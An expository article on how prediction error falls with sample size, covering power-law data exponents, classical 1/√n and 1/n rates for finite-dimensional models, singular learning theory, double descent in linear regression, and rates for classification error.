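# How prediction error falls with sample size in finite- and infinite-dimensional models

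## Learning curves and their exponents

A learning curve plots a learning system's performance against its experience. In machine learning, this is usually a predictor's average error on new cases against the number of training examples. The error tends to fall quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Over a wide range of sample sizes, the avoidable error often follows a power law, so each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of it. That fraction can be a half or only a few per cent, and theorists still disagree about what determines it.

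*The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) traces the learning curve to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 counted how many repetitions a person needs to memorise lists of meaningless syllables. Ebbinghaus tested recall of the same syllables his subject had studied, whereas a machine learning curve measures performance on cases absent from the training data. This is a harder test, and it is the reason the theory is difficult.

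### Losses, noise and excess error

Suppose that a learning algorithm has a sample of n examples. Each example pairs an input x with its correct output y: a photograph with the name of the object in it, or a stretch of text with the word that comes next. The examples come independently from one fixed but unknown probability distribution. From the sample the algorithm produces a predictor h, a rule that gives an output for any input, and a loss function L(y, h(x)) puts a number on each mistake. The average loss over all the new cases that the distribution could produce is the predictor's error. Another sample of the same size would have led to another predictor with another error, so the definition averages once more, over samples:

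E(n) = average, over all samples of size n, of the error of the predictor that the algorithm learns from the sample.

This function of n is the learning curve.

Prediction error depends on the choice of loss. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Absolute loss is the distance between the true number and the predicted one, and squared loss is the square of that distance. Log loss, which applies to predictors that output probabilities, is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. Language models are trained on log loss, usually called cross-entropy. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the actual next word a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 nats on that word, and a model that gave it 1/100 has a loss of 4.6 nats.

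Some error remains however much data a predictor has. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a gambler who knows this and always bets on heads still loses 40% of the bets. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.6 before every toss has an average squared loss of 0.24 and an average log loss of 0.673. This remaining error is the irreducible error, and a predictor's excess error is its total error minus the irreducible error. Theories of learning curves are about the excess. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021), which poses the central question here, uses "error" to mean the test loss with the irreducible error already subtracted.

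If a forecaster announces 0.5 for a coin whose bias is 0.6, the expected squared loss rises by 0.01 and the expected log loss by 0.0201. Halving the error, with a forecast of 0.55, reduces these excesses to about a quarter, 0.0025 and 0.0051. Such losses are called locally quadratic because a small error raises them by an amount proportional to its square. Under absolute loss, if the task is to guess the coin's bias itself, halving the error only halves the loss. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives a general version of this result. If a predictor is off by at most η everywhere, its excess error is at most proportional to η under absolute loss and to η² under squared loss. The η² bound also holds for log loss as long as no predicted probability gets close to zero. The same improvement in a predictor can therefore look twice as fast on a logarithmic scale under squared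 or log loss as under absolute loss.

A model class that is too simple also puts a floor under the error. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship stays wrong however many points it has. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, writes the excess error as the sum of an approximation error, the gap between the best predictor in the class and the best predictor of any kind, and an estimation error, which comes from having only n examples. Only the estimation error shrinks with more data. If a curve levels off at 0.2, the shares due to noise and to approximation error cannot be determined from the curve alone.

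### The data exponent

The power law that gives the subject its shape is

E(n) = E∞ + A·n^(−β),

where E∞ is the floor, A is a constant and β is the data exponent. Taking logarithms of the excess gives log(E(n) − E∞) = log A − β·log n. On a plot with both axes logarithmic the excess error is therefore a straight line that slopes downward with steepness β, and a change in A moves the whole line up or down without tilting it.

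A learning curve need not follow a power law. Viering and Loog also collected exponential curves, and some that get worse with more data, and concluded that no single model covers them all. Where a power law does hold, it holds only over a limited range of sample sizes. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), which reports a large set of measurements from the Chinese company Baidu, sketches a typical curve that starts flat, while the model has too few examples to do better than guessing, then follows a power law, and finally flattens again near the irreducible error.

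The estimate of β is very sensitive to the floor, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the true curve is 0.2 + n^(−1/2), so that the error is 0.3 at 100 examples and 0.21 at 10,000. Drawing a straight line through these two errors on logarithmic axes, without first subtracting the 0.2, gives an exponent of about 0.08 instead of 0.5. In practice the floor is unknown and must be fitted together with A and β. Shlapentokh-Rothman (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, found that this three-parameter form fits the test error of image classifiers well, but that small changes in the measurements change the individual parameters considerably. A reported exponent is of little use without the floor, the loss and the range of n used in the fit.

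Novikov asks by what factor the sample must grow to halve the error, and the answer shows what an exponent means in practice. If c times as much data halves the excess error A·n^(−β), then (cn)^(−β) = ½·n^(−β), so c = 2^(1/β). This factor depends on neither A nor n, so it is the same at every point on the curve.

| Data exponent β | Data needed to halve the excess error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth | Excess error left after ten times more data |
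|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 10% |
| 1/2 | 4 times | 100 times | 32% |
| 0.3 | about 10 times | about 2,150 times | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times | 79% |

The last row should most worry anyone who buys data. With β = 0.1, a model trained on a trillion words would need about a thousand trillion to halve its excess error and about a million trillion to halve it again.

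### Models with finitely and infinitely many dimensions

Estimating the bias of a coin is a simple example of learning from data. The model has one parameter, the probability of heads, and the obvious estimate is the fraction of heads so far. For a fair coin, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth is 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000. A hundred times as much data makes the distance ten times smaller, so β = 1/2 under absolute loss. Under squared or log loss, β = 1, because the error grows roughly as the square of the distance. A model like this, whose number of parameters d does not grow with the data, is finite-dimensional. Fitting a line through points is another example, with d = 2.

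An infinite-dimensional model is needed to learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for all possible words from examples. Knowing the labels of a million words doesn't help predict the label of a new one, and because there are infinitely many possible words, no finite list of parameters can describe every way of labelling them. The error after n examples depends on how often words appear that were not in the sample, and so on how common the rare words are. The learning curve can therefore fall at very different speeds. Hutter built his theory on this example.

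A neural network has a fixed number of weights, so it is formally finite-dimensional, but this tells us very little about its learning curve at the sizes people use. The coin's rates come from the central limit theorem, and Hutter points out that the argument covers models with more data than parameters, while many modern networks have more parameters than data. Engineers also enlarge the network as the data grows, so d is no longer fixed.

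### Sample size, model size and training steps

Published curves plot error against at least three different quantities, and all of them go by similar names. Plotting error against sample size shows the benefit of more information, against model size the benefit of a larger network, and against training steps the benefit of more computation. A training step is one small adjustment of the parameters on a batch of examples. Novikov warns that calling a learning curve exponential or a power law is meaningless without saying which axis is meant, and in some simple settings the same problem gives an exponential along one axis and a power law along another.

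A data exponent can be measured only in the data-limited regime, where model size and training time are ample and the amount of data limits the error. Hestness and colleagues reached the limit of this regime in speech recognition. A network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million parameters stopped at around 860 hours. Beyond those points, more recordings barely reduced the error because the networks were too small.

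Training steps and sample size are easy to confuse. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish them by the information available to the algorithm. When training repeatedly passes over a fixed dataset of n examples, the curve against steps measures how much the algorithm can extract from a constant amount of information, and it levels off at E(n). In the curve against sample size, the amount of information grows.

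In one-pass training, error falls with the same exponent whether it is plotted against sample size or training steps. If each example is used once and each step uses a batch of b examples, then t steps use n = bt examples, so an error of A·n^(−β) equals A·b^(−β)·t^(−β). The batch size affects only the constant. Hutter lists three settings where this holds: online learning, where examples arrive one at a time; artificial data, which a program can generate afresh at every step; and the training of very large language models such as GPT-3.

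The third case was only roughly true when he wrote it. According to OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), GPT-3 trained on less than half of its main source, a filtered crawl of the web, but went through a smaller collection of web pages 2.9 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. Sources that it covered more than once made up about a third of the training mix. Repetition has since become more common because the supply of text grows more slowly than demand for it. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), Chai and Xiong measured the effect of repetition on language models of up to 361 million parameters. On a second pass, a repeated token (a word or a piece of one) was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. By eight passes, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 of a fresh one where training was long relative to model size, and zero or less where it was short.

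A curve plotted against "training tokens" is a curve against sample size if the run made one pass over the data, and nearly so if it made two, but not if it made eight. Many scaling studies count processed tokens, including repeats, and Zhao and Ren do the same when they summarise those studies. Even in a single pass, n and t rise together, so the curve alone cannot show whether the error fell because the model had more information or because it had more time to adjust.

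### The next example and the running average

When examples arrive in sequence, one can record the error on the next example or the average error over all examples so far. The first is the learning curve as defined above, since example n + 1 is a fresh draw that the predictor has not met. The second is

Ē(N) = (1/N)·[E(0) + E(1) + … + E(N−1)].

When the error falls slowly, averaging changes the constant but not the exponent. If E(n) = A·n^(−β) with β below 1, then Ē(N) ≈ A/(1−β)·N^(−β), so the constant is twice as large at β = 1/2 and 1.4 times as large at β = 0.3. At β = 1 the average falls as (log N)/N. For β above 1 it falls only as 1/N, however large β is. An algorithm that errs on the first example and never again has an average error of exactly 1/N, and Hutter notes that no average can fall faster. A plot of the average will therefore show a power law with exponent 1 even when the true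 error drops exponentially.

Hutter still recommends the running average for the slow learning curves of deep learning, because individual losses are noisy. Under 0-1 loss, a single run produces a string of zeros and ones. If the true error rate is 1%, each outcome has a standard deviation of about 10%, ten times the error rate, so seeing the curve requires averaging well over a hundred runs. The running average of a single long run is already smooth.

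The average also still reflects the early examples, which can be useful or a nuisance. In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) made images in which the red channel held the digit to recognise and the green and blue channels held irrelevant digits. After 100,000 examples, networks given all three channels did about as well on held-out images as networks given only red. The summed log loss was about 300 nats lower for the red-only networks, and most of that gap arose in the first 2,000 examples or so, while the other networks were still learning to ignore the green and blue channels.

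### Hutter's question

For finite-dimensional models, the exponent β is 1/2 under absolute loss and 1 under a locally quadratic loss, except in noise-free classification, where the error can fall exponentially. Deep networks mostly do not follow these rates. Hestness and colleagues found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 across translation, language modelling, images and speech, and *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) reports exponents mostly between 0.16 and 0.34 for models of tabular data. Hutter conjectures that exponents like these require data of unbounded complexity, meaning data whose information no finite-dimensional model can fully capture. That would explain why the exponent is not 1/2 or 1, but not what determines its value instead.

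## Estimating a fixed number of parameters

Estimating the bias of a coin is enough to derive both classical exponents. A model with d parameters has a different constant but the same exponents. Several of the derivation's assumptions fail for large neural networks.

### One coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, and a learner estimates p by the share of heads in n tosses. Each toss has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent tosses divides the variance by n. The standard deviation of the estimate is therefore √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.5/√n for a fair coin. The effect of this estimation error on prediction depends on the loss function.

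Absolute loss is the distance between the estimate and the true probability, which for a fair coin averages about 1/√(2πn), or 0.4/√n. Hestness and colleagues prove this by grouping all 2^n possible sequences of tosses by their number of heads. For even n, the average distance is the number of sequences with exactly n/2 heads, divided by 2^(n+1). Stirling's approximation for factorials then gives 1/√(2πn). The average squared loss requires no counting because it is the variance of the estimate, p(1 − p)/n.

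If the learner gives heads a probability q, the expected log loss is −p·ln q − (1 − p)·ln(1 − q). This is smallest at q = p, where its slope is zero and its curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)), so for q close to p the excess is about (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). Since (q − p)² averages p(1 − p)/n, the factor p(1 − p) cancels and the excess log loss averages about 1/(2n), whatever the bias. The probability of heads can be estimated more accurately for a lopsided coin than for a fair one, but an error of the same size increases the log loss more.

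| Loss, for a fair coin | Average excess after n tosses | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | Data exponent β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.4/√n | 0.04 | 0.004 | 1/2 |
| Squared | 1/(4n) | 0.0025 | 0.000025 | 1 |
| Log (nats) | 1/(2n) | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 1 |

The last row needs a qualification. A learner who has seen only heads estimates the probability of tails as zero, so the log loss on the first tail is infinite. The chance that a fair coin lands the same way in all 100 tosses is about 1 in 10^30, but that is enough to make the expected loss infinite. The usual remedy, Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the counts, which makes the expected loss finite, and it still approaches 1/(2n).

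*Scaling laws of recovering Bernoulli* (Cho, 2020), a blog post prompted by OpenAI's measurements of scaling laws, compares the log loss after n coin tosses with the loss after Δ more. The gain is Δ/n times a factor that depends on how well the old and new tosses match the true bias. The average of this factor is of order 1/n, so the expected gain is of order Δ/n², as a curve of 1/(2n) requires. If the factor did not shrink with n, the loss would fall logarithmically, with no floor.

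### From one parameter to d

Now suppose a bag holds d coins with different biases. For each example, we draw coin i with probability θᵢ, note which coin it is, and toss it. After n examples coin i has had about nθᵢ tosses, so its excess log loss is 1/(2nθᵢ). The next example involves this coin with probability θᵢ, so the coin contributes θᵢ · 1/(2nθᵢ) = 1/(2n) to the expected excess loss, and the d coins together contribute d/(2n). Rare coins contribute no more than common ones because the learner estimates their biases poorly but seldom has to predict their tosses. This calculation assumes that even the rarest coin has been tossed many times. Hutter works out a squared-loss version, with words in place of coins and noisy yes-or-no labels in place of tosses, and finds that the error falls as 1/n when the number of words is finite.

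The same result holds for models whose parameters do not separate so neatly. Let w stand for the d parameters and w* for the values with the lowest expected log loss. The learner uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values ŵ with the lowest average log loss on the sample. Near w* the expected loss has no slope, so a second-order expansion gives

excess ≈ ½ (ŵ − w*)ᵀ H (ŵ − w*),

where H is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives, or curvatures, of the expected loss. On the sample, though, the average loss does have a slope g at w*, because the sample is not perfectly representative. This slope is an average of n independent random vectors with mean zero. By the central limit theorem it is approximately normal, with covariance G/n, where G is the covariance of the slope for a single example. The sample minimum lies where the sample slope vanishes, at ŵ − w* ≈ −H⁻¹g. Substituting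 this and averaging over samples gives

expected excess ≈ tr(H⁻¹G)/(2n),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the model is correct, meaning that some w reproduces the true distribution, then under log loss G and H are the same matrix. H⁻¹G is then the identity matrix, its trace is d, and the excess log loss is d/(2n). As with the coin, directions in which errors cost more are those that the data pin down more precisely.

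If no w reproduces the true distribution, G and H differ and the trace replaces d. For example, a model might assume that measurements scatter around an unknown mean with variance 1 when the true variance is 4. The estimated mean has variance 4/n and the curvature is 1, so the excess is 2/n instead of 1/(2n), and the single parameter adds as much error as four would in a correct model. The exponent is still 1. This excess does not include the approximation error.

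Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, derived this law for every regular model, meaning roughly one with an invertible H and a smooth loss. They also found that the training loss is as far below the model's best achievable loss as the test loss is above it, so the gap between training and test loss is twice the excess. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari defined a neural network's complexity as its effective parameter count, and used it to choose a network suited to the number of examples.

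### The total cost of learning

When a learner predicts each example before seeing it, having to estimate d parameters adds about d/(2k) nats to its log loss on the k-th example. The total over n examples is about (d/2)·ln n. For a model with 1,000 parameters, this is about 6,900 nats after a million examples, and the next million add only about 350.

Jorma Rissanen showed in the 1980s that no prediction method can achieve a total below (d/2)·ln n to leading order, except on a negligible set of parameter values. In 1990 Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron calculated the total for Bayesian predictors down to the constant term. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains the factor of one half with a code that first records the parameters, rounded to a grid, and then the data. Parameter values closer together than about 1/√n cannot be distinguished using n examples, so the grid needs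 only about √n points per parameter. Recording which point was chosen takes ln √n = ½·ln n nats per parameter.

No estimator can guarantee an error that falls faster than 1/n, either. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) proves this for estimating the probabilities of k possible outcomes, a model with k − 1 parameters. For any estimator, there is a distribution on which the excess log loss is at least a constant times k/n at least half the time. The constant in the proof is only about four millionths, so the result establishes the rate but gives little information about the size of the error.

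### The shape of the loss at its minimum

Hutter traces the exponents 1/2 and 1 to the central limit theorem, which puts the estimate within about 1/√n of the best parameters. The exponent then depends only on how the loss grows with distance from its minimum. If the loss grew as the fourth power of that distance, the error would fall as n^(−2). Hutter regards other exponents as possible but rare.

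On this account, the coin arguments of Hestness and colleagues and of Cho are both instances of the central limit theorem. Cho attributed the scaling laws to log loss combined with a particular kind of model, but Hutter objects that any locally quadratic loss gives the same rate. Cho later added a note recommending Hutter's paper as the better explanation.

Hestness and colleagues suggest that their n^(−1/2) rate also holds for an "absolute KL-divergence" (KL divergence is another name for excess log loss). This is right if the absolute value of each term is taken separately. Without the absolute values, the first-order errors on heads and tails have opposite signs and cancel, which leaves the squared term, so excess log loss falls as n^(−1).

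### Too few examples for the parameters

The expansion above needs n to be much larger than d. Linear regression, which predicts a number y as a weighted sum of d inputs, shows exactly what happens otherwise. Suppose that the true relationship is linear with noise of variance σ², that the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and that the learner uses least squares, the weights with the smallest total squared error on the sample. For n > d + 1, the expected excess squared error is exactly

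σ²d/(n − d − 1).

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) contains a short proof. For given inputs, the errors in the weights have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the n-by-d table of inputs. The excess error is the trace of Σ times this matrix, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Averaged over samples, (XᵀX)⁻¹ equals Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1), so the average excess error is σ²d/(n − d − 1). When n is large, this approaches σ²d/n, which with normal noise corresponds to an excess log loss of d/(2n), the same law as before.

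Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, shows that no distribution of inputs makes the problem much easier, because the worst-case excess error over all possible true weights is always at least σ²d/(n − d + 1). No method has a smaller worst case than least squares. Under some conditions on the inputs, the leading term σ²d/n remains valid even when the true relationship is not linear. With fewer examples than parameters, the worst case is infinite, because the sample contains no information about some directions and the true weights along them could be arbitrarily large.

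If the true weights are bounded, the excess error can also be estimated for n below d. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) does this for d = 1,000, σ = 0.1 and a true weight vector of length 1. When n is below d, infinitely many weight vectors fit the sample perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the shortest. Its excess error is approximately (1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n). The first term comes from the directions the sample doesn't cover, and the second from noise.

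| Examples n | Excess squared error, d = 1,000 | Large-sample law σ²d/n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.011 |
| 990 | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| 1,010 | 1.1 | 0.0099 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.0091 |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.00010 | 0.0001 |

Increasing the sample from 900 to 990 examples raises the error from 0.19 to about five times that, and it takes about 1,054 examples to bring it back down to 0.19. At n = d, only one setting of the weights fits every data point exactly, including the noise. Nakkiran explains the peak by noting that the last example lies almost entirely in directions that earlier examples already cover, with only a small component in the remaining direction. To estimate the weight along that direction, the learner in effect divides by this small component, which magnifies the noise.

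The peak comes from the fitting method, not the data. *What causes the test error?* (2020) cites a proof that well-tuned ridge regression, which penalises large weights, can remove the peak. Nakkiran notes that deep networks can also get worse with more data.

In this model, a shortage of data doesn't by itself explain the small exponents of deep learning. Above n = d the curve is steeper than the law, with a local exponent of 2 at 2,000 examples and 1.1 at 10,000. Below n = d the local exponent is 0.11 at 100 examples, similar to those in deep learning, but it rises to 0.94 at 500. The inputs here vary equally in every direction, though. When inputs vary very unequally, as in kernel regression, a power law can hold over a wide range of sample sizes.

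The condition that n be much larger than d is also harder to meet than it sounds. The word-level language models of Hestness and colleagues had a vocabulary of 10,004 symbols. A table of the probability of each symbol given the previous one would have about 100 million free parameters. This model is finite-dimensional, but its 1/n law could not begin until the text was much longer than 100 million words. Because most pairs of words are rare, it would begin much later than that.

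### Redundant parameters

The derivation also requires H to be invertible, so that any small change in the parameters changes the predictions. Neural networks violate this condition. For example, if a network predicts y as a·b·x but y does not depend on x, every pair (a, b) with a = 0 or b = 0 is correct, so the loss is flat along these two lines. Statisticians call such models singular.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory analyzes singular models by measuring how much of the parameter space has close to the lowest possible loss. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the example of an excess loss of a²b² on the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1. The excess is below 0.0001 on about 5.6% of this square. If the excess were a² + b², which has a single best point, the share would be 0.008%. In general, the share of parameters with excess loss below a small t shrinks as t^λ, apart from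 logarithmic factors, where λ is the model's learning coefficient. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, which would be 1 for two parameters, but the a²b² example has λ = 1/2.

After n examples, the parameters still compatible with the data are roughly those with an excess below 1/n. They make up about n^(−λ) of all parameter values, so singling them out takes λ·ln n nats in total, instead of (d/2)·ln n. Each new example adds about λ/n to this total. Watanabe proved that λ/n is the leading term of the expected excess log loss for Bayesian prediction, which averages the predictions of all parameter values, weighting each by its probability given the data. The expected excess therefore still falls as 1/n.

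Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) apply this to neural networks in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*. The coefficient λ is at most d/2 and may be much smaller, so a network can learn as if it had far fewer parameters. λ is also smaller when the true distribution is simpler. Predicting with a single best-fitting set of weights instead of a Bayesian average gives an excess error of C/n, where C is generally larger than λ.

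These results assume that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution. *Asymptotic Learning Curve and Renormalizable Condition in Statistical Learning Theory* (Watanabe, 2010) gives a condition under which the theory's universal learning curves still hold when the model is singular and this assumption is false. It also studies a case where the condition fails and the curve behaves differently. According to *Math for AI safety*, it is still a central open question whether the theory describes the solutions that gradient descent finds.

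### Parameters that mark an edge

In some families the estimate converges faster than 1/√n. For example, if observations are drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown limit, the largest value seen so far is a good estimate of the limit. On average it falls short by a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the limit, which is about 1% after 100 observations and 0.01% after 10,000. Doubling the average of the observations is also a valid estimate, but it is typically off by about 6% after 100 observations and 0.6% after 10,000. The argument from the central limit theorem fails here because the likelihood jumps to zero as soon as the assumed limit drops below an observation, so the negative log-likelihood has no smooth minimum to expand around. The expected error in the estimated limit falls as 1/n under absolute loss and 1/n² under squared loss.

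Log loss again has an exponent of 1, because the faster convergence is offset by a steeper loss. If the learner assumes a range 1% too wide, every probability is about 1% too low, so the excess log loss is proportional to the error rather than its square. A Bayesian predictor with a suitable prior has an excess of about 1/n, twice the regular value for one parameter. *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993) proves the corresponding result for noise-free yes-or-no classifiers with d parameters, whose log loss falls as d/n whatever their architecture. The boundary between the two labels acts as an edge, but the error rate of these classifiers follows different rules.

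### The prediction for language models

In each of these cases, log loss has an exponent of 1 once n is large enough. Language models also use log loss, so the finite-dimensional prediction for them is 1, although people often quote 1/2. Hestness and colleagues mention both values. They compare their translation results with 1/2, which is reasonable because they scored translation by the share of wrong tokens. They scored their language models by cross-entropy (log loss), however, and found exponents below 0.1. At an exponent of 0.07, ten times as much text removes 15% of the excess error, compared with 90% at an exponent of 1.

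GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. The d/(2n) law would give an excess loss of 0.29 nats per token, but there is no reason to expect the law to hold with fewer than two tokens per parameter. If a network of this size were trained on more and more text, its excess over the lowest loss it could reach should eventually fall as 1/n.

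## Classification error: from exponential decay to arbitrarily slow learning

A gambler who estimates a coin's bias at 0.57 when it is 0.6 still bets on heads, as would someone who knew the true bias. Log loss and squared loss penalise the remaining error in the estimate, but 0-1 loss counts only wrong decisions, and a decision can become right after finitely many examples. Classification error can therefore fall much faster than the d/(2n) rate for log loss, though it can also fall more slowly than any power of n.

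### Finite lists of rules

Suppose that a learner must choose a rule, which gives every input the label 0 or 1, from a class H. The class contains |H| rules, a finite number, and one of them never errs. The learner picks any rule that fits all n examples. Let ε be the smallest error rate among the imperfect rules. An imperfect rule gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, and all n right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. There are fewer than |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|(1 − ε)^n. If none does, the learner's rule is perfect. Since no error rate exceeds 1,

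E(n) ≤ |H|(1 − ε)^n.

With 1,000 rules and ε = 5%, this bound is uninformative below about 135 examples, where it exceeds 1. It falls from 0.035 at 200 examples to about one in a million at 400, a local exponent of nearly 15. On logarithmic axes the bound gets steeper without limit as the sample grows.

Noise slows the decay but leaves it exponential. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) gives a short proof. Let ε now be the gap between the best error rate in the class and the next best. The learner chooses the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample. It can choose a worse rule only if some rule's error rate on the sample differs from its true error rate by at least ε/2, which has probability at most 2|H|e^(−ε²n/2). For 1,000 rules and a gap of 5 percentage points, this bound drops below 1 only after about 6,100 examples.

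The exponential decay comes from the gap between the rules, and it can occur with other losses too. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, prove it for squared loss when the learner chooses from a finite list of predictors. A continuous parameter such as a coin's bias has no such gap, because other values lie arbitrarily close to the true one.

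### Thresholds on a line

A threshold rule gives the label 1 to every number from t upwards and 0 to every number below, as a pass mark does. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there is no noise. The true threshold then lies between the largest example with label 0 and the smallest with label 1. Each end of this gap is on average about 1/n from the threshold. A learner who picks the midpoint has an average error rate of about 1/(2n), which is 0.5% after 100 examples and 0.005% after 10,000, so β = 1. The proof for finite classes fails here because some thresholds lie arbitrarily close to the true one, so there is no smallest nonzero error ε.

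Error can fall exponentially even when the class is infinite. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and the label is 1 when the input is at or above an unknown threshold. The learner predicts 0 everywhere until it sees an example with label 1, and from then on uses the smallest number seen with label 1 as its threshold. It makes no errors once the sample includes the smallest number at or above the true threshold that has positive probability. If that probability is p, the expected error after n examples is at most the chance of missing this number, (1 − p)^n.

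### The VC dimension and worst-case rates

The standard measure of a class's richness is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single point either label, but can never label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Rules that divide a plane by a straight line have VC dimension 3. If there is no largest number, the VC dimension is infinite.

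The classical theory asks for the best error a learner can guarantee against the least favourable data source at each sample size. For a class of VC dimension v in the realizable case, where some rule in the class makes no errors, the answer is of order v/n. A bad source shows why it cannot be lower. Take v points that the class can label in every way, give v − 1 of them probability ε each and put the remaining probability on the last point. A rare point is missing from the sample with probability (1 − ε)^n, and the learner then guesses its label wrongly half the time, so the expected error is at least

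½(v − 1)·ε(1 − ε)^n.

This expected error is largest at ε = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 0.18(v − 1)/n. An arbitrary rule that fits the sample can have an error larger than v/n by a factor of log(n/v). In 2016 Steve Hanneke removed this factor with a majority vote among rules fitted to overlapping parts of the sample.

In the agnostic case there may be no perfect rule, and the worst-case excess error over the best rule in the class is of order √(v/n). Suppose the v points are equally common and that, at each point, one label has probability ½ + γ and the other ½ − γ, with γ small. The learner needs on the order of 1/γ² examples of a point to tell which label is more likely, but sees only about n/v. If γ is around √(v/n), the learner often guesses wrong, and each wrong guess raises the error probability at that point by 2γ. For v = 100 and a million examples, v/n is 0.0001 and √(v/n) is 0.01.

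### Labels close to coin-flips

In most real problems, the labels are noisy but not all close to coin-flips. Suppose that the probability of label 1 rises steadily with the input and passes through ½ at the true threshold. Misplacing the threshold by δ then adds an excess error of order δ², because the affected strip has width δ and one label is only slightly more likely than the other there. Only the roughly δn examples between the two thresholds help distinguish them, and the noise in this comparison is of order √(δ/n). The learner cannot reliably reject the wrong threshold while δ² is below √(δ/n), that is, while δ is below n^(−1/3). The excess error therefore falls as n^(−2/3), which is between n^(−1/2) and n^(−1).

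Alexandre Tsybakov's noise condition, which he first proposed with Enno Mammen in 1999, generalises this example. It requires that the share of inputs whose probability of label 1 lies within t of ½ is at most of order t^q, and that the best possible rule belongs to the class. A larger q means fewer ambiguous inputs. If a rule disagrees with the best one on a share D of the inputs, at least half of those have label probabilities at a distance of order D^(1/q) or more from ½, so the excess error is at least of order D^(1+1/q). The noise in comparing the two rules on the sample is of order √(vD/n). Setting the two equal gives an excess error of order

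(v/n)^((1+q)/(2+q)).

| q | Ambiguous inputs | Data exponent β | Data needed to halve the excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No restriction | 1/2 | 4 times |
| 1 | Share within t of ½ is of order t | 2/3 | 2.8 times |
| 2 | Share within t of ½ is of order t² | 3/4 | 2.5 times |
| Unlimited | None within some fixed distance of ½ | 1 | 2 times |

Every exponent between 1/2 and 1 occurs for some q. The best general upper bound was larger than the lower bound by a logarithmic factor, and closing this gap was an open problem for twenty years. Hanneke, Wang and Xu closed it in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) with an algorithm that divides the inputs into regions by noise level. Under suitable noise conditions, fast rates are possible even when the best possible rule is outside the class, though the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample may then no longer be the best choice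 (*Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, 2019).

This qualifies Hutter's rule that finite-dimensional models have exponents of 1/2 or 1. In the threshold example, the learner assumes only that there is a threshold, and the exponent is 2/3. With the same data, a learner who knows that the probability of label 1 follows a two-parameter logistic curve can locate the threshold to within about 1/√n, and the excess error then falls as 1/n. None of these exponents is as small as those that Hestness and colleagues measured.

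### Worst cases and fixed sources

In both worst-case constructions the data source changes with the sample size. The rare points have probability 1/(n + 1), and the coin-flips have a bias of about √(v/n). In practice, additional data usually comes from the same source. If ε stays at 1%, a single rare point contributes an expected error of ½ε(1 − ε)^n, which falls from 0.0018 at 100 examples to 0.0000002 at 1,000. The worst choice of ε at 1,000 examples gives 0.00018. For any fixed ε the error falls exponentially, but the largest error over all ε falls only as 1/n. Experiments by Cohn and Tesauro in the early 1990s also found that errors fell much faster than the worst-case theory predicted.

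Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, built a theory of rates for fixed sources. A class is learnable at rate R(n) if a single algorithm satisfies E(n) ≤ C·R(cn) for every realizable source, where the constants C and c may depend on the source. In the worst-case theory the constants must be the same for all sources. They proved that every class with at least three rules falls into exactly one of three categories:

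- its best rate is e^(−n);
- its best rate is 1/n;
- it requires arbitrarily slow rates.

In the last category, the error still tends to zero for every source. But for any learner and any function R(n) that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a source on which the error is at least of order R(n) at infinitely many sample sizes. No class has a best rate of n^(−1/2) or 1/n². The best rate for a class must hold for all sources, so the error curve for an individual source can have a different shape.

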